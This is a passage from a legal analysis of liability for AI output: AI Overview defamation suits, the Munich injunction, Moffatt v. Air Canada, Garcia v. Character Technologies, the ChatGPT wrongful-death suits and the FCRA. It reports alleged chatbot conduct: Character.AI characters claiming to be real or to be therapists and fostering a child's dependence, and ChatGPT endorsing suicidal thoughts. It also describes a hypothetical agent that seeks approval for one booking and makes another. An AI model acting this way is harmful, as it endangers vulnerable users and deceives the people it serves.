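Google made its broadest warning argument in Illinois, against James Keene. Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025), a legal news item that does not name him, describes an AI Overview stating that the plaintiff had an old drug conviction and was serving a life sentence for multiple murders. By November 2025 Google had asked the federal judge in Chicago to dismiss the case, and the parties estimated that a trial would take about a week.

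In a brief filed on January 12, 2026, Google argued that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, because disclaimers accompany them (Mealey's, 2026). This argument covers everyone who uses Google's search engine, whereas OpenAI could rely on one journalist's scepticism and the odd behaviour of one chat. If Google were right, an AI Overview could hardly defame anyone, however specific the accusation, and it would be difficult to see why Google puts these summaries above its search results.

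Keene's history makes the argument harder to accept. He did go to prison and later helped the FBI, and the television miniseries *Black Bird* tells his story. A reader who half remembered it might easily have believed the invented part of the summary despite the notice.

No court seems to have ruled on Google's argument yet. The Volokh Conspiracy, which follows these lawsuits closely, had reported no decision by mid-November 2026. Keene has amended his complaint, and Google's alleged private apology gives him evidence, which Starbuck lacks, of what Google knew. But his case is in federal court, where his account must be plausible, not merely possible.

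### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, which installs solar panels in Minnesota, probably has the strongest American claim against Google, *LTL LED v. Google* (LTL LED is the company's legal name). In September 2024 its employees found an AI Overview that began "According to recent news reports" and described a nonexistent lawsuit by the Minnesota attorney general against the company for deceiving its customers.

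The complaint attached to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) addresses each of the four sources that Google's summary cited. One was a customer review. Another was the attorney general's 2022 announcement, which named ten solar businesses and lenders that he was suing, but not Wolf River. The third, a local radio station's report on that lawsuit, did not mention Wolf River either. The fourth was a newspaper article about hidden fees. Wolf River denies that the article mentioned a lawsuit against it, but does not claim that the article never mentioned the company. Google's AI may therefore have combined a story that involved Wolf River with a lawsuit against other companies.

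Google's autocomplete also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" and "Wolf River Electric lawsuit Minnesota settlement" to people who typed the company's name. Users who accepted these suggestions got more false summaries, including one that listed the company as a solar lender, although it does not lend money. Google says autocomplete reflects what people search for. If so, the false summaries may have led worried customers to search for the lawsuit, and their searches may have led Google to suggest it to others.

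Unlike Walters, Wolf River can point to customers who acted on what they read. One asked about the lawsuit in March 2025, heard from the chief executive that Google's text was false, and cancelled a $150,000 contract anyway. A general warning about AI mistakes would probably not have reassured a customer who cancelled even after the company's specific denial. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, figures that Google can challenge.

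The courts have so far decided only which court should hear the case. Google moved it from state to federal court in June 2025, but a defendant must do this within 30 days of learning that more than $75,000 is at stake, and Wolf River had already given the $24.7 million figure in a letter that March. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to the Minnesota state court on January 9, 2026. Nobody appears to have reported a ruling on the defamation claim since then.

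Volokh thinks that Wolf River is not a public figure, in which case it would ordinarily have to prove only negligence. But the company also wants presumed damages, and under *Gertz* a private plaintiff must prove actual malice to get them when the statement concerns a public issue, as a consumer fraud suit by an attorney general probably does. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), Minnesota's supreme court also required companies that sue the media over matters of legitimate public interest to prove actual malice, while individuals had to prove only negligence. The Volokh Conspiracy noted that four of Wolf River's officers are also plaintiffs because some of the Overviews named them. They could probably rely on negligence whatever happens to the company's claim.

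To use the *Jadwin* rule, Google would have to argue that it is part of the media, which would be hard to reconcile with its argument in Illinois that nobody takes its summaries as fact.

If negligence is enough, Wolf River has a more concrete argument than Walters did. Google's AI had the four cited pages, and at least two of them did not contain the company's name. An expert could test how often Overviews include accusations against businesses that are not named in the cited sources, and whether a simple automatic comparison of each Overview with its sources would catch the error.

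### The Munich ruling

A few months after the Minnesota ruling, judges in Munich considered very similar facts. A German publisher sells its books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). In January 2026, two such searches produced AI Overviews. One began, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". The summaries described subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never happened and frequent changes of name. These accusations concerned other firms unconnected to the publisher. The first source in both summaries was a law firm's warning about another business, and it did not mention the publisher.

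The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred the companies to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still gave much the same answer, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. On May 28 the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I, 2026) issued an interim injunction forbidding Google to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

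The publishers sought an injunction, not damages. German courts can order someone to stop unlawfully interfering with a company's reputation whether or not they were at fault, so the judges did not have to ask what Google knew or whether it had been careful.

The German judges had to decide whose statement the output was. German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes the harm, from an indirect one, who only contributes to what somebody else does. Courts had long treated search engines as indirect interferers, so Google usually had to act only after someone told it about an obvious violation.

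The judges held that Google was a direct interferer. Its Overview answered the user's question with a "Yes", summarised the material in new words under its own headings, and ended with advice. Most importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. They did not apply the EU's AI Act, which they thought only lets injured parties complain to a regulator, but they borrowed its concept of a provider to describe Google's role.

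#### Search results and autocomplete

Google relied on two decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 the court held that a search engine does not have to check web pages before listing them. It reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that their operators generally have no contact with the people who write the pages and so cannot investigate the content.

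The Munich judges thought that neither reason applied. Links already make the internet usable, and a summary above them is a convenience. Google can also find out whether a summary goes beyond its sources by comparing the two, without contacting anyone. At the hearing, Google claimed that liability would make AI search impossible, but it offered nothing to support this.

The 2013 autocomplete decision was harder to set aside. In it, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that suggestions were Google's own content but required Google to act only after learning of a possible violation. The Munich judges replied that a suggestion is only a search query, whereas an Overview gives an answer. That difference matters to readers, but it does not explain why Google should have to find false answers before anyone complains. The judges left open whether the duty to check begins only with a complaint,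 because the publishers had complained in two ways. If it does, Google has less reason to prevent errors in advance. The judges did reject Google's position that it had to act only on obvious violations.

They also worried that people like the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue. The law firm had written nothing about the publishers, so they could not demand that it withdraw anything. If Google also had to act only on obvious violations, a false statement that needed some investigation might stay online indefinitely.

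#### "Users can check the links"

At the hearing, Google argued that users know they should not blindly trust AI and can follow the links to check. The judges accepted that users might be able to check, but held that a speaker is generally still liable for a statement that further research could disprove. German courts had already applied this rule where people read only a newspaper's front page. If a headline makes a complete claim, the publisher cannot escape liability by correcting it in the article inside. An Overview also makes a complete claim, and the judges observed that it would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

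The Munich judges added that the text contained no indication that it might be unreliable. Google did offer further information about the sources, but users had to click a three-dot menu beside the summary to see it. The court therefore did not consider a visible notice directly under the answer. Its reasoning suggests that a general notice would probably not have helped, since a notice also just tells readers to check for themselves. But the judges did treat the absence of any caution as a point against Google, and a court faced with a prominent warning could distinguish their ruling.

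PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) cites a study of 300,000 search terms, which found that clicks on the top-ranking pages fell by 34.5% when an AI Overview appeared. This suggests that many people stop at the summary. The evidence is indirect, because it covers clicks on ordinary search results rather than on the links inside the summary, and people who want a simple fact may have no reason to check the summary. Still, it fits Volokh's doubts about the theory that a chatbot's answer is just a first attempt at research.

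Even a reader who follows a link to the source may not find the mistake. Sergii Grybniak is suing Google and X because their AI products stated that a federal court had ruled he committed securities fraud. The SEC had accused him of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens, but the court had found only that he sold them without registering the offering, as The Volokh Conspiracy explains. He then settled without admitting anything. A user who opened the SEC's announcement would have read about fraud and probably thought the AI was right, unless they noticed the difference between what the SEC alleged and what the court decided.

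#### Opinion under German law

The Munich judges also decided that the summary's phrase about dubious business practices was opinion, because it mixed fact and judgment too closely to separate. German law protects even badly reasoned opinions, but gives them much less weight when they rest on false facts. The phrase rested mainly on the invented connection to other companies, so it lost its protection. American courts would probably have reached the same result by asking whether the phrase implied false facts.

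The judges added that nobody at Google held the opinion. It was the result of an algorithm, not "a conviction held by the persons making the statement", in PPC Land's translation. They also regarded AI search as mainly a commercial service, so they gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' reputation. A developer gains nothing in the United States by arguing that its model has no beliefs, and in Munich the absence of belief weakened Google's opinion defence.

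The burden of proof also differed. Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, and it offered customer reviews complaining about service and unfulfilled orders. The judges did not think the reviews proved that the publisher tricked people into subscriptions. On a less damaging claim, that the publisher worked with a particular debt collector, the publishers had the burden of proof and lost. They also lost on a statement that appeared in neither Overview.

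By the time of the hearing, a new version of Google's summaries included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. This was far better than a general notice because it specified the mistake to avoid. It also suggests that the AI could give a correct answer. The judges issued the injunction anyway, because Google had not given a binding undertaking and they could not rule out that the false text would return.

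Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International (2026), and no higher court decision has been reported. Volokh wrote in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that the American analysis would probably be similar in many ways, although a temporary injunction would be harder to get. That seems right where a company has ignored a complaint. Without a complaint, an American plaintiff would have to prove fault, which the Munich publishers did not have to do.

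### Other German rulings

In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court ruled against a German surgeon who had sued Google over an AI Overview. The court accepted that a false Overview could in principle unlawfully obstruct a business under competition law. But it found that the text he objected to was not false, so Google did not need a warning to win.

Courts have since applied several other areas of law to the problem. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists a Hamburg ruling that applied personality rights to something a chatbot made up, and a May 2026 ruling in which the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law. Vetrugno thinks German courts are converging on the view that a company is responsible for what its AI produces. That may be premature, since most of these are rulings by lower courts on different statutes. However, the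 Hamm judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle much of the question nationwide.

Some disputes over AI Overviews aren't about accuracy. In *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the law firm Grünecker discusses the Munich ruling alongside one from Berlin a few days later. LG Berlin II (2026) considered a trademark complaint about Google's AI listing cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. A warning about mistakes would be irrelevant there, because users had asked for imitations and received them.

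### What each court was asked

The defence looks more successful or less so depending on the question and the stage of the case.

| Case | Question before the court | Stage | Treatment of the warning argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | Could a public figure conceivably win damages? | Before any evidence | Judge refused to consider warnings that were not in the record |
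| Keene's case, federal court in Illinois | Has a public figure stated a plausible claim? | Early motion, complaint since amended | No reported ruling |
| *LTL LED v. Google*, Minnesota | Should the case be in state or federal court? | Before any reported ruling on defamation | Not considered |
| The publishers' case, Munich | Should Google stop repeating the claims? | Interim order, on provisional evidence | Judges held that users' ability to check was no excuse |
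| The surgeon's case, Frankfurt | Did a false summary obstruct a business? | First court to hear the case | Not needed, because the summary was not false |

So no court has yet decided, on full evidence, whether a visible warning protects Google. The rulings in Georgia and Munich can both be right because the courts applied different tests. In Georgia, Judge Cason asked whether one sceptical journalist could reasonably have believed a story, and OpenAI's fault mattered to her decision. The Munich judges asked how an average reader would understand a summary, and fault did not matter. An American judge hearing a case that involves a reader like Wolf River's customer will have to apply a test between the two.

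Google holds most of the evidence that would help such a judge. It can find out how often people who see an Overview open any of its links, and whether they open more of them when a warning is more prominent. If people rarely open the links, Google will find it hard to maintain its argument about ordinary users. Starbuck can now request such records in his case, although those about Google's chatbots will be more relevant to him than those about search.

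## Moffatt v. Air Canada and Garcia v. Character Technologies: claims other than defamation

Wolf River Electric never agreed to Google's terms, and its complaint was about what other people read. A disclaimer should be more useful against people who lose money or come to harm by relying on a chatbot themselves, because they have usually seen the accuracy warning and accepted the terms of use. Air Canada made two arguments of this kind in an early case over a refund and lost on both.

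### The airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the lower price within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, Air Canada did not accept claims after the trip, as explained on the bereavement travel page that the chatbot's answer linked to.

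Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price. An Air Canada employee later admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused a refund. Moffatt claimed C$880 in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, mostly without lawyers.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada had not said this explicitly and never explained its reasoning. The argument would have been odd even for a human employee, since companies are normally liable for what their staff tell customers at work. Rivers held that a chatbot is just part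 of a website, and that a company is responsible for all the information on its website.

Moffatt had not named a legal claim, but Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found a duty of care in one sentence because Moffatt was the airline's customer, whereas the investors who sued rating agencies had struggled to show that the agencies owed them one. Air Canada also could not have called the chatbot's answer an opinion, since the answer described the airline's own refund policy.

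Air Canada's better argument was that Moffatt could have followed the link. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or why they should have to check one against the other. S&P had won with a similar argument in *First Equity*, but S&P was summarising other companies' documents, whereas Air Canada was the authority on its own fares. A notice beside the chatbot saying that only the linked page was binding might have changed the result, because it would have given Moffatt a reason to doubt the chatbot, which Rivers found was missing.

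Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but it did not give the tribunal a copy. Rivers therefore never decided whether those terms could have protected it. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The damages should have been $20 higher, because the decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour.)

Air Canada, which deployed the chatbot, paid the damages. Rivers did not ask who had built the chatbot, and Air Canada gave him no information about it. The conversation took place nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the airline was probably not using a large language model, but Rivers's reasoning does not depend on the technology. A company that is responsible for what its chatbot says, as it is for its web pages, has a reason to test the chatbot or limit it to approved answers. The developer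 has the same incentive only if its customers demand better accuracy or make it cover their losses.

Moffatt would have had a much weaker claim if the wrong answer about Air Canada's fares had come from a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. OpenAI was not selling the ticket, it tells users to check important information, and the airline's own page was the obvious place to check. So an accuracy warning gives a developer some protection against claims by users who lose money, at least when the chatbot does not represent the company whose rules they asked about.

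### A notice that the words are made up

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots that play invented characters on the app Character.AI. He became deeply attached to one based on a *Game of Thrones* character, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked.

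The app displayed a notice reminding users that everything the characters said was made up. This notice labels the whole conversation as fiction, which goes further than warning about mistakes, and Volokh accepts that such a label can defeat a defamation claim. But Garcia alleged that the company had designed the app in a way that made a child dependent on it, and had released it without adequate safeguards. She did not complain that her son had believed a false fact, and a boy can come to depend on a character even if he knows it is invented.

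Garcia also alleged that the characters undermined the notice, because some insisted that they were real people and others carried labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist". On May 21, 2025, federal judge Anne Conway of the Middle District of Florida allowed a deceptive trade practices claim based partly on these allegations to proceed. Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that a character's claim to be real is part of the content, not marketing, and that a character labelled as a therapist sounds more like gameplay than an offer of treatment. This objection is reasonable for an adult who has chosen to play a game but less convincing for a distressed child.

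Conway also let most of the other claims proceed, including negligence and failure to warn. For the failure-to-warn claim, the relevant notice would have been one about the app's dangers, because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of them. A notice that the characters' words were invented did not warn her of those dangers.

The product liability claims survived in a limited form. Conway held that the app was a product where the claims concerned its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", and she cited the lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems. Goldman calls the distinction nonsensical because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does, and because design choices are also expression. He seems to be right about the allegation that the characters encouraged dependence, which a jury could not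 assess without reading the conversations. But a jury could decide whether the app should have checked a user's age without reading any of them.

Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, since Google had allegedly built the original model and helped integrate it into the app. On this approach, a developer may be liable for a product that another company offers to the public, whereas in *Moffatt* only the deployer paid. Goldman fears that model makers would respond by refusing to let other companies build on their models. Garcia also alleged that Google employees had warned in 2021 that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text, and Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. Goldman notes that Google might have answered by showing what it or Character Technologies had since fixed.

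Google never had to, because Garcia agreed to settle with the defendants in January 2026. Character Technologies announced its bankruptcy that October. In early December it reported that a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. Buyers in bankruptcy sales usually take a business free of its old debts, so anyone with an unsettled claim against the company may recover little. This makes Conway's ruling on Google more important, because a judgment does little to deter a company that cannot pay it.

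### Whether the output is speech

Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. It compared its characters to those in video games, and cited failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output of the company's language models is speech "at this stage". Courthouse News overstated this when it reported that she found the models "are not speech". Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that she also agreed that the company could assert its users' right to receive the characters' "speech".

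She relied partly on Justice Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. Barrett asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners let an AI tool decide which posts are hateful and remove them.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had already argued for protecting AI output as speech in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They accept that a model has no rights of its own, and rely on the company's right to speak and its users' right to read the output and use it in their own work. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) likewise treats output as reflecting the developer's expressive choices, and urges a higher court to review Conway's ruling. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise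 it.

Peter Salib, a law professor, takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that a video game's designers have a message to convey, while the makers of a general chatbot build it to produce almost anything, including ideas they have never considered and would reject. He thinks its answers are no more their speech than a child's remarks are her parents' speech. He adds that the answers aren't the user's speech either, because asking a question doesn't make someone the author of the reply. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison similarly argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that models have no intentions, so their output is not speech and users have no right to receive it as speech.

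Garcia made the argument from intention too, citing *Texas v. Johnson*, the Supreme Court's flag-burning decision. Under its test, courts ask whether someone meant to convey a particular message. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company replied that its characters engage in "pure speech", so the court didn't need to look for intent. The company has the better reading of the case, because courts use the test to decide when conduct counts as expression and don't ordinarily apply it to words. But the company did not identify a speaker in its reply. Goldman thinks strings of words are obviously speech, and accepts that a court could ask whose speech they are.

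The answer probably varies with the output. A developer chooses the training data, rewards some kinds of answer and writes rules about what the model should refuse to discuss. When a chatbot declines to write propaganda for a political party, it is following something much like an editorial policy. ChatGPT's invented sentence about Mark Walters didn't reflect any such policy, and OpenAI would have been glad to prevent it.

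### Claiming the words and disowning them

A developer has its strongest First Amendment argument if the output is its own speech, but that also makes it the speaker of the harmful statement. Character Technologies could hardly have told one judge that the characters' messages were its protected expression and another that it was not responsible for them. In Goldman's reading, the defendants avoided this problem by relying on users' right to receive content. They did not have to say whether they publish anything, and could still deny it if someone sued for defamation. OpenAI preserved the same option in *Walters*, where it suggested that an erroneous output from software is not a publication. Moody's did not have this problem because it had always presented its ratings as its own opinions.

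A developer that claims a model's output as its own speech may also lose its immunity under Section 230, which covers only information that someone else provided. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a dangerous challenge sued over the app's video recommendations. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reasoned that if a platform's choice of videos is its own expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230. The case for immunity is weaker still when the company's model wrote the words.

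Disowning the content can be similarly awkward for a developer. Google's old notice under Bard, that its text "doesn't represent Google's views", would have fit poorly with a claim that the text was Google's expression. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since a newspaper has a constitutional right to choose which letters it prints and need not agree with any of them. But a newspaper is liable for a libel in a letter it chose to print, and a company can likewise be responsible for publishing a view it rejects.

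Even if a court accepts that the output is speech, the plaintiff may still win. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a California radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station, reasoning that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury just because words caused it. The station was urging its listeners to act at that moment, which a song does not do. Plaintiffs will argue that a chatbot talking with one user is closer to the disc jockey than to a song.

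### The suits against OpenAI

Several California suits that will test these arguments are now before one judge, Ethan Schulman. On February 3, 2026, Murphy (2026), in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, ordered the coordination of suits filed in different counties, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) put their number at twelve. By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts or gave people information on how to harm themselves. In the latest suit, the father of a 15-year-old in Lebanon alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when his son spoke of suicide. OpenAI can't call that part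 of the complaint an attack on an opinion, because it concerns what the system failed to do.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If it is a product, the plaintiffs need not prove carelessness. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a seller also cannot use disclaimers or waivers to defeat an otherwise valid claim for injury caused by a new product. OpenAI relied on such terms in its November 2025 answer to one of the coordinated suits, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died that April. It cited terms under which users accept that they use ChatGPT at their own risk and will not treat it as their only source of factual information. It also argued that Adam had broken its rules and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. The term about factual information does not fit the case well, since his parents are not complaining about wrong facts.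 California also generally allows minors to cancel their contracts.

By the start of December, reportedly no judge had decided whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its output is speech. The 2026 rulings were mostly procedural. In April, Judge Seeborg, who had refused Meta immunity in *Bouck*, refused to stop a federal suit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the case stopped because of a similar one in state court, but Seeborg refused because the federal case concerns Soelberg's own death and the state case concerns his mother's.

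The same month, state judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked until a further hearing, after his former girlfriend said he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, a day before she sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Kahn did not need to classify anything ChatGPT had written as fact or opinion, because the order concerned who could use the service.

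In September OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. The opinion defence has so far played little visible part in the suits over physical harm.

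### Mushrooms and trading signals

Accuracy matters more in a few medical cases. In one, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures, and that she died as a result (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In another, a Florida pastor says wrong advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). OpenAI will presumably rely on its warnings and on the case of the mushroom pickers.

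In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, Judge Sneed (1991) addressed decisions that treated aeronautical charts as products. He compared a chart to a compass, because both are technical tools that people use directly. He thought software "that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be another example. He considered *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* more like a book on how to use a compass, which is "pure thought and expression".

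A dosing schedule for one patient resembles both a book and a chart. Like a book, it consists of words and numbers that the patient could question or show to a doctor. But if the model worked it out from her own prescription, she would use it more like a chart, to find out what to do next. Much would depend on what a court thinks a chatbot is designed to do. The developer would say that it is designed to produce useful text and did so, while the parents would say that it is designed to answer questions correctly, which is roughly how the companies advertise it.

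Putnam was also further removed from the error than OpenAI is. It had bought finished copies of the book from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited it. The pickers asked that publishers at least be required to print a notice that they had not checked the text and could not guarantee its accuracy. Sneed thought this unnecessary because publishers do not guarantee accuracy anyway. OpenAI displays a similar notice, which may help it more as evidence of care than as proof that it had no duty.

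The Second Circuit took a different view of words in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000). AVCO sold a computer program, Recurrence, that signaled when to buy or sell currency futures, and the company told users to follow the signals without second-guessing them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates those markets, said AVCO had to register as a trading adviser. AVCO replied that the First Amendment protected the program's messages.

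The court held that it did not. Because customers were supposed to obey automatically, the words worked like a command that starts or stops a machine, even though the command passed through a human being instead of a circuit. The program conveyed no ideas for anyone to consider, so the usual reasons for protecting speech did not apply. The holding depended on how AVCO sold Recurrence, and a newsletter explaining why the Swiss franc might rise would have been treated differently. The court also upheld a finding that AVCO had committed fraud in its advertising.

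So the same words may be protected in one setting and not in another. "Sell your francs today" is advice if a chatbot gives its reasons and the user decides whether to act. It looks much more like a Recurrence signal if the developer markets the tool as something to follow without thinking. A developer that wants the protection of *Winter* therefore has a reason to explain its model's answers and encourage users to question them, although many users would pay more for a tool they didn't have to question.

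### When the model acts

An AI agent goes a step beyond Recurrence because it can place the trade itself. If a user asks an agent to pay a builder and it sends the money to the wrong account, nobody has asserted anything that could be true or false, so the developer has no statement to call an opinion. The reasoning in *Vartuli* suggests that the First Amendment would not help the developer either, since a payment instruction is a command to a bank's computer that no human reads. Some actions, such as posting a review or writing to a newspaper, would raise the speech question again because they produce something for people to read.

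The accuracy warning also loses much of its force, because users can "check important information" only if they have time between reading the output and suffering the consequences. A developer can give them that time by making the agent ask for approval before it pays. If the agent shows the wrong account number and the user approves it, the developer can fairly argue that the user should have looked. That argument weakens if the agent asks for approval fifty times a day and the developer knows that people stop reading. The request for approval is also a statement, and it can be false. An agent that asks permission to book a refundable ticket, and then books a nonrefundable one, has given the user false information about a fact, which is the kind of claim Moffatt won.

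Contract terms would then matter more than the notice. Courts are far more willing to enforce a cap on damages when the user has lost money than when someone has been hurt. But a cap would not bind anyone outside the contract, such as a business whose records the agent deleted.

Users may also have to pay for an AI agent's mistake before they can seek compensation. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no human reviewed what it did. A user whose agent buys the wrong ticket is therefore probably bound to the airline, much as Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot, and must then try to recover the price from a developer whose terms limit what it owes. Air Canada might have been in the same position if its chatbot had paid out refunds itself. The airline would have lost money on refunds its policy did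 not allow, and Moffatt would have had no reason to sue.

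## The Fair Credit Reporting Act and newer laws that limit disclaimers

The judges in the chatbot cases have been applying general rules about defamation, carelessness and contracts, and a legislature can replace those rules. In 1970 the US Congress did so for credit bureaus, which keep files on how people repay their debts and sell reports to lenders, landlords and employers. (Other laws govern rating agencies such as Moody's.)

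Before 1970, credit bureaus defended themselves much as Google did against Robby Starbuck. In *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), James Andrews, a professor of business administration, writes that they called themselves passive compilers, denied that they had published anything or that anyone had relied on it, and argued that nobody could verify their sources. Courts usually sided with the bureaus, applying a qualified privilege that protects someone who passes on damaging information in good faith to a person with a legitimate reason to want it. The subject of a false report generally had to prove malice, and a careless mistake, such as confusing two people with the same name, was not malice.

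### A duty to have reasonable procedures

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" about the person in a report, without trying to settle what kind of speech the report is. A bureau can make a mistake without being liable, but its procedures must be reasonable, and good faith is not enough.

People can see their own files, learn who has recently received reports on them, and dispute what they find. The bureau must then investigate, normally within 30 days, and delete anything it cannot verify. A bureau that breaks these rules carelessly owes the person their actual losses and legal fees. If it breaks them deliberately or recklessly, it can owe $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of any loss, plus punitive damages. In return, Congress barred most defamation and negligence suits over information in the files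 unless someone supplied it with malice or an intent to injure. The bureaus therefore kept something like their old privilege, but it no longer protected them from every claim.

A hedge does not satisfy the duty. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because a report from the credit bureau TransUnion flagged him as a "potential match" for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, not dates of birth. At the Supreme Court in 2021, TransUnion argued that "potential match" was at worst misleading, not literally false. The Court answered that being labelled a potential terrorist is a harm much like being labelled a terrorist. But it let only 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the case seek damages in federal court, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to any business.

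The Act covers only companies that gather or evaluate information about people to supply reports for decisions such as lending and hiring. If an employer asks a general chatbot about Colin Marsh, the invented bookkeeper, the developer can argue that it never intended to supply such reports and that its terms forbid that use. This kind of disclaimer does not always work either. Spokeo, which compiles profiles of people, said it was not a credit bureau while marketing the profiles to recruiters, and in 2012 it paid $800,000 to settle with the Federal Trade Commission.

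The duty also concerns only facts that can be checked. The Second Circuit held in 2023 that an entry is inaccurate under the Act only if the error is objectively and readily verifiable, which is close to *Milkovich*'s requirement of provable falsity. A bureau that reported a conviction Marsh never had could be liable, but it probably would not be liable for reporting his fraud score of 87.

### The builder who was not bankrupt

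The Act protects individuals, so a company with a false credit report usually has to sue for defamation. Greenmoss Builders, a Vermont contractor, sued Dun & Bradstreet for telling five subscribers in July 1976 that Greenmoss had filed for bankruptcy. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet, Inc. v. Greenmoss Builders, Inc.* (1985), Greenmoss's president learned of the report the same day from his bank, while discussing future financing. A 17-year-old paid by Dun & Bradstreet to read bankruptcy filings had attributed a former Greenmoss employee's petition to the company, and nobody had followed the usual practice of checking with the business. Dun & Bradstreet sent the subscribers a correction about a week later but twice refused to name them to Greenmoss.

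A jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages. The trial judge came to doubt his jury instructions because *Gertz* seemed to require proof of actual malice for presumed or punitive damages. Vermont's highest court restored the award, reasoning that a credit reporting firm is not part of the media. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award 5–4 for a different reason, without a majority opinion.

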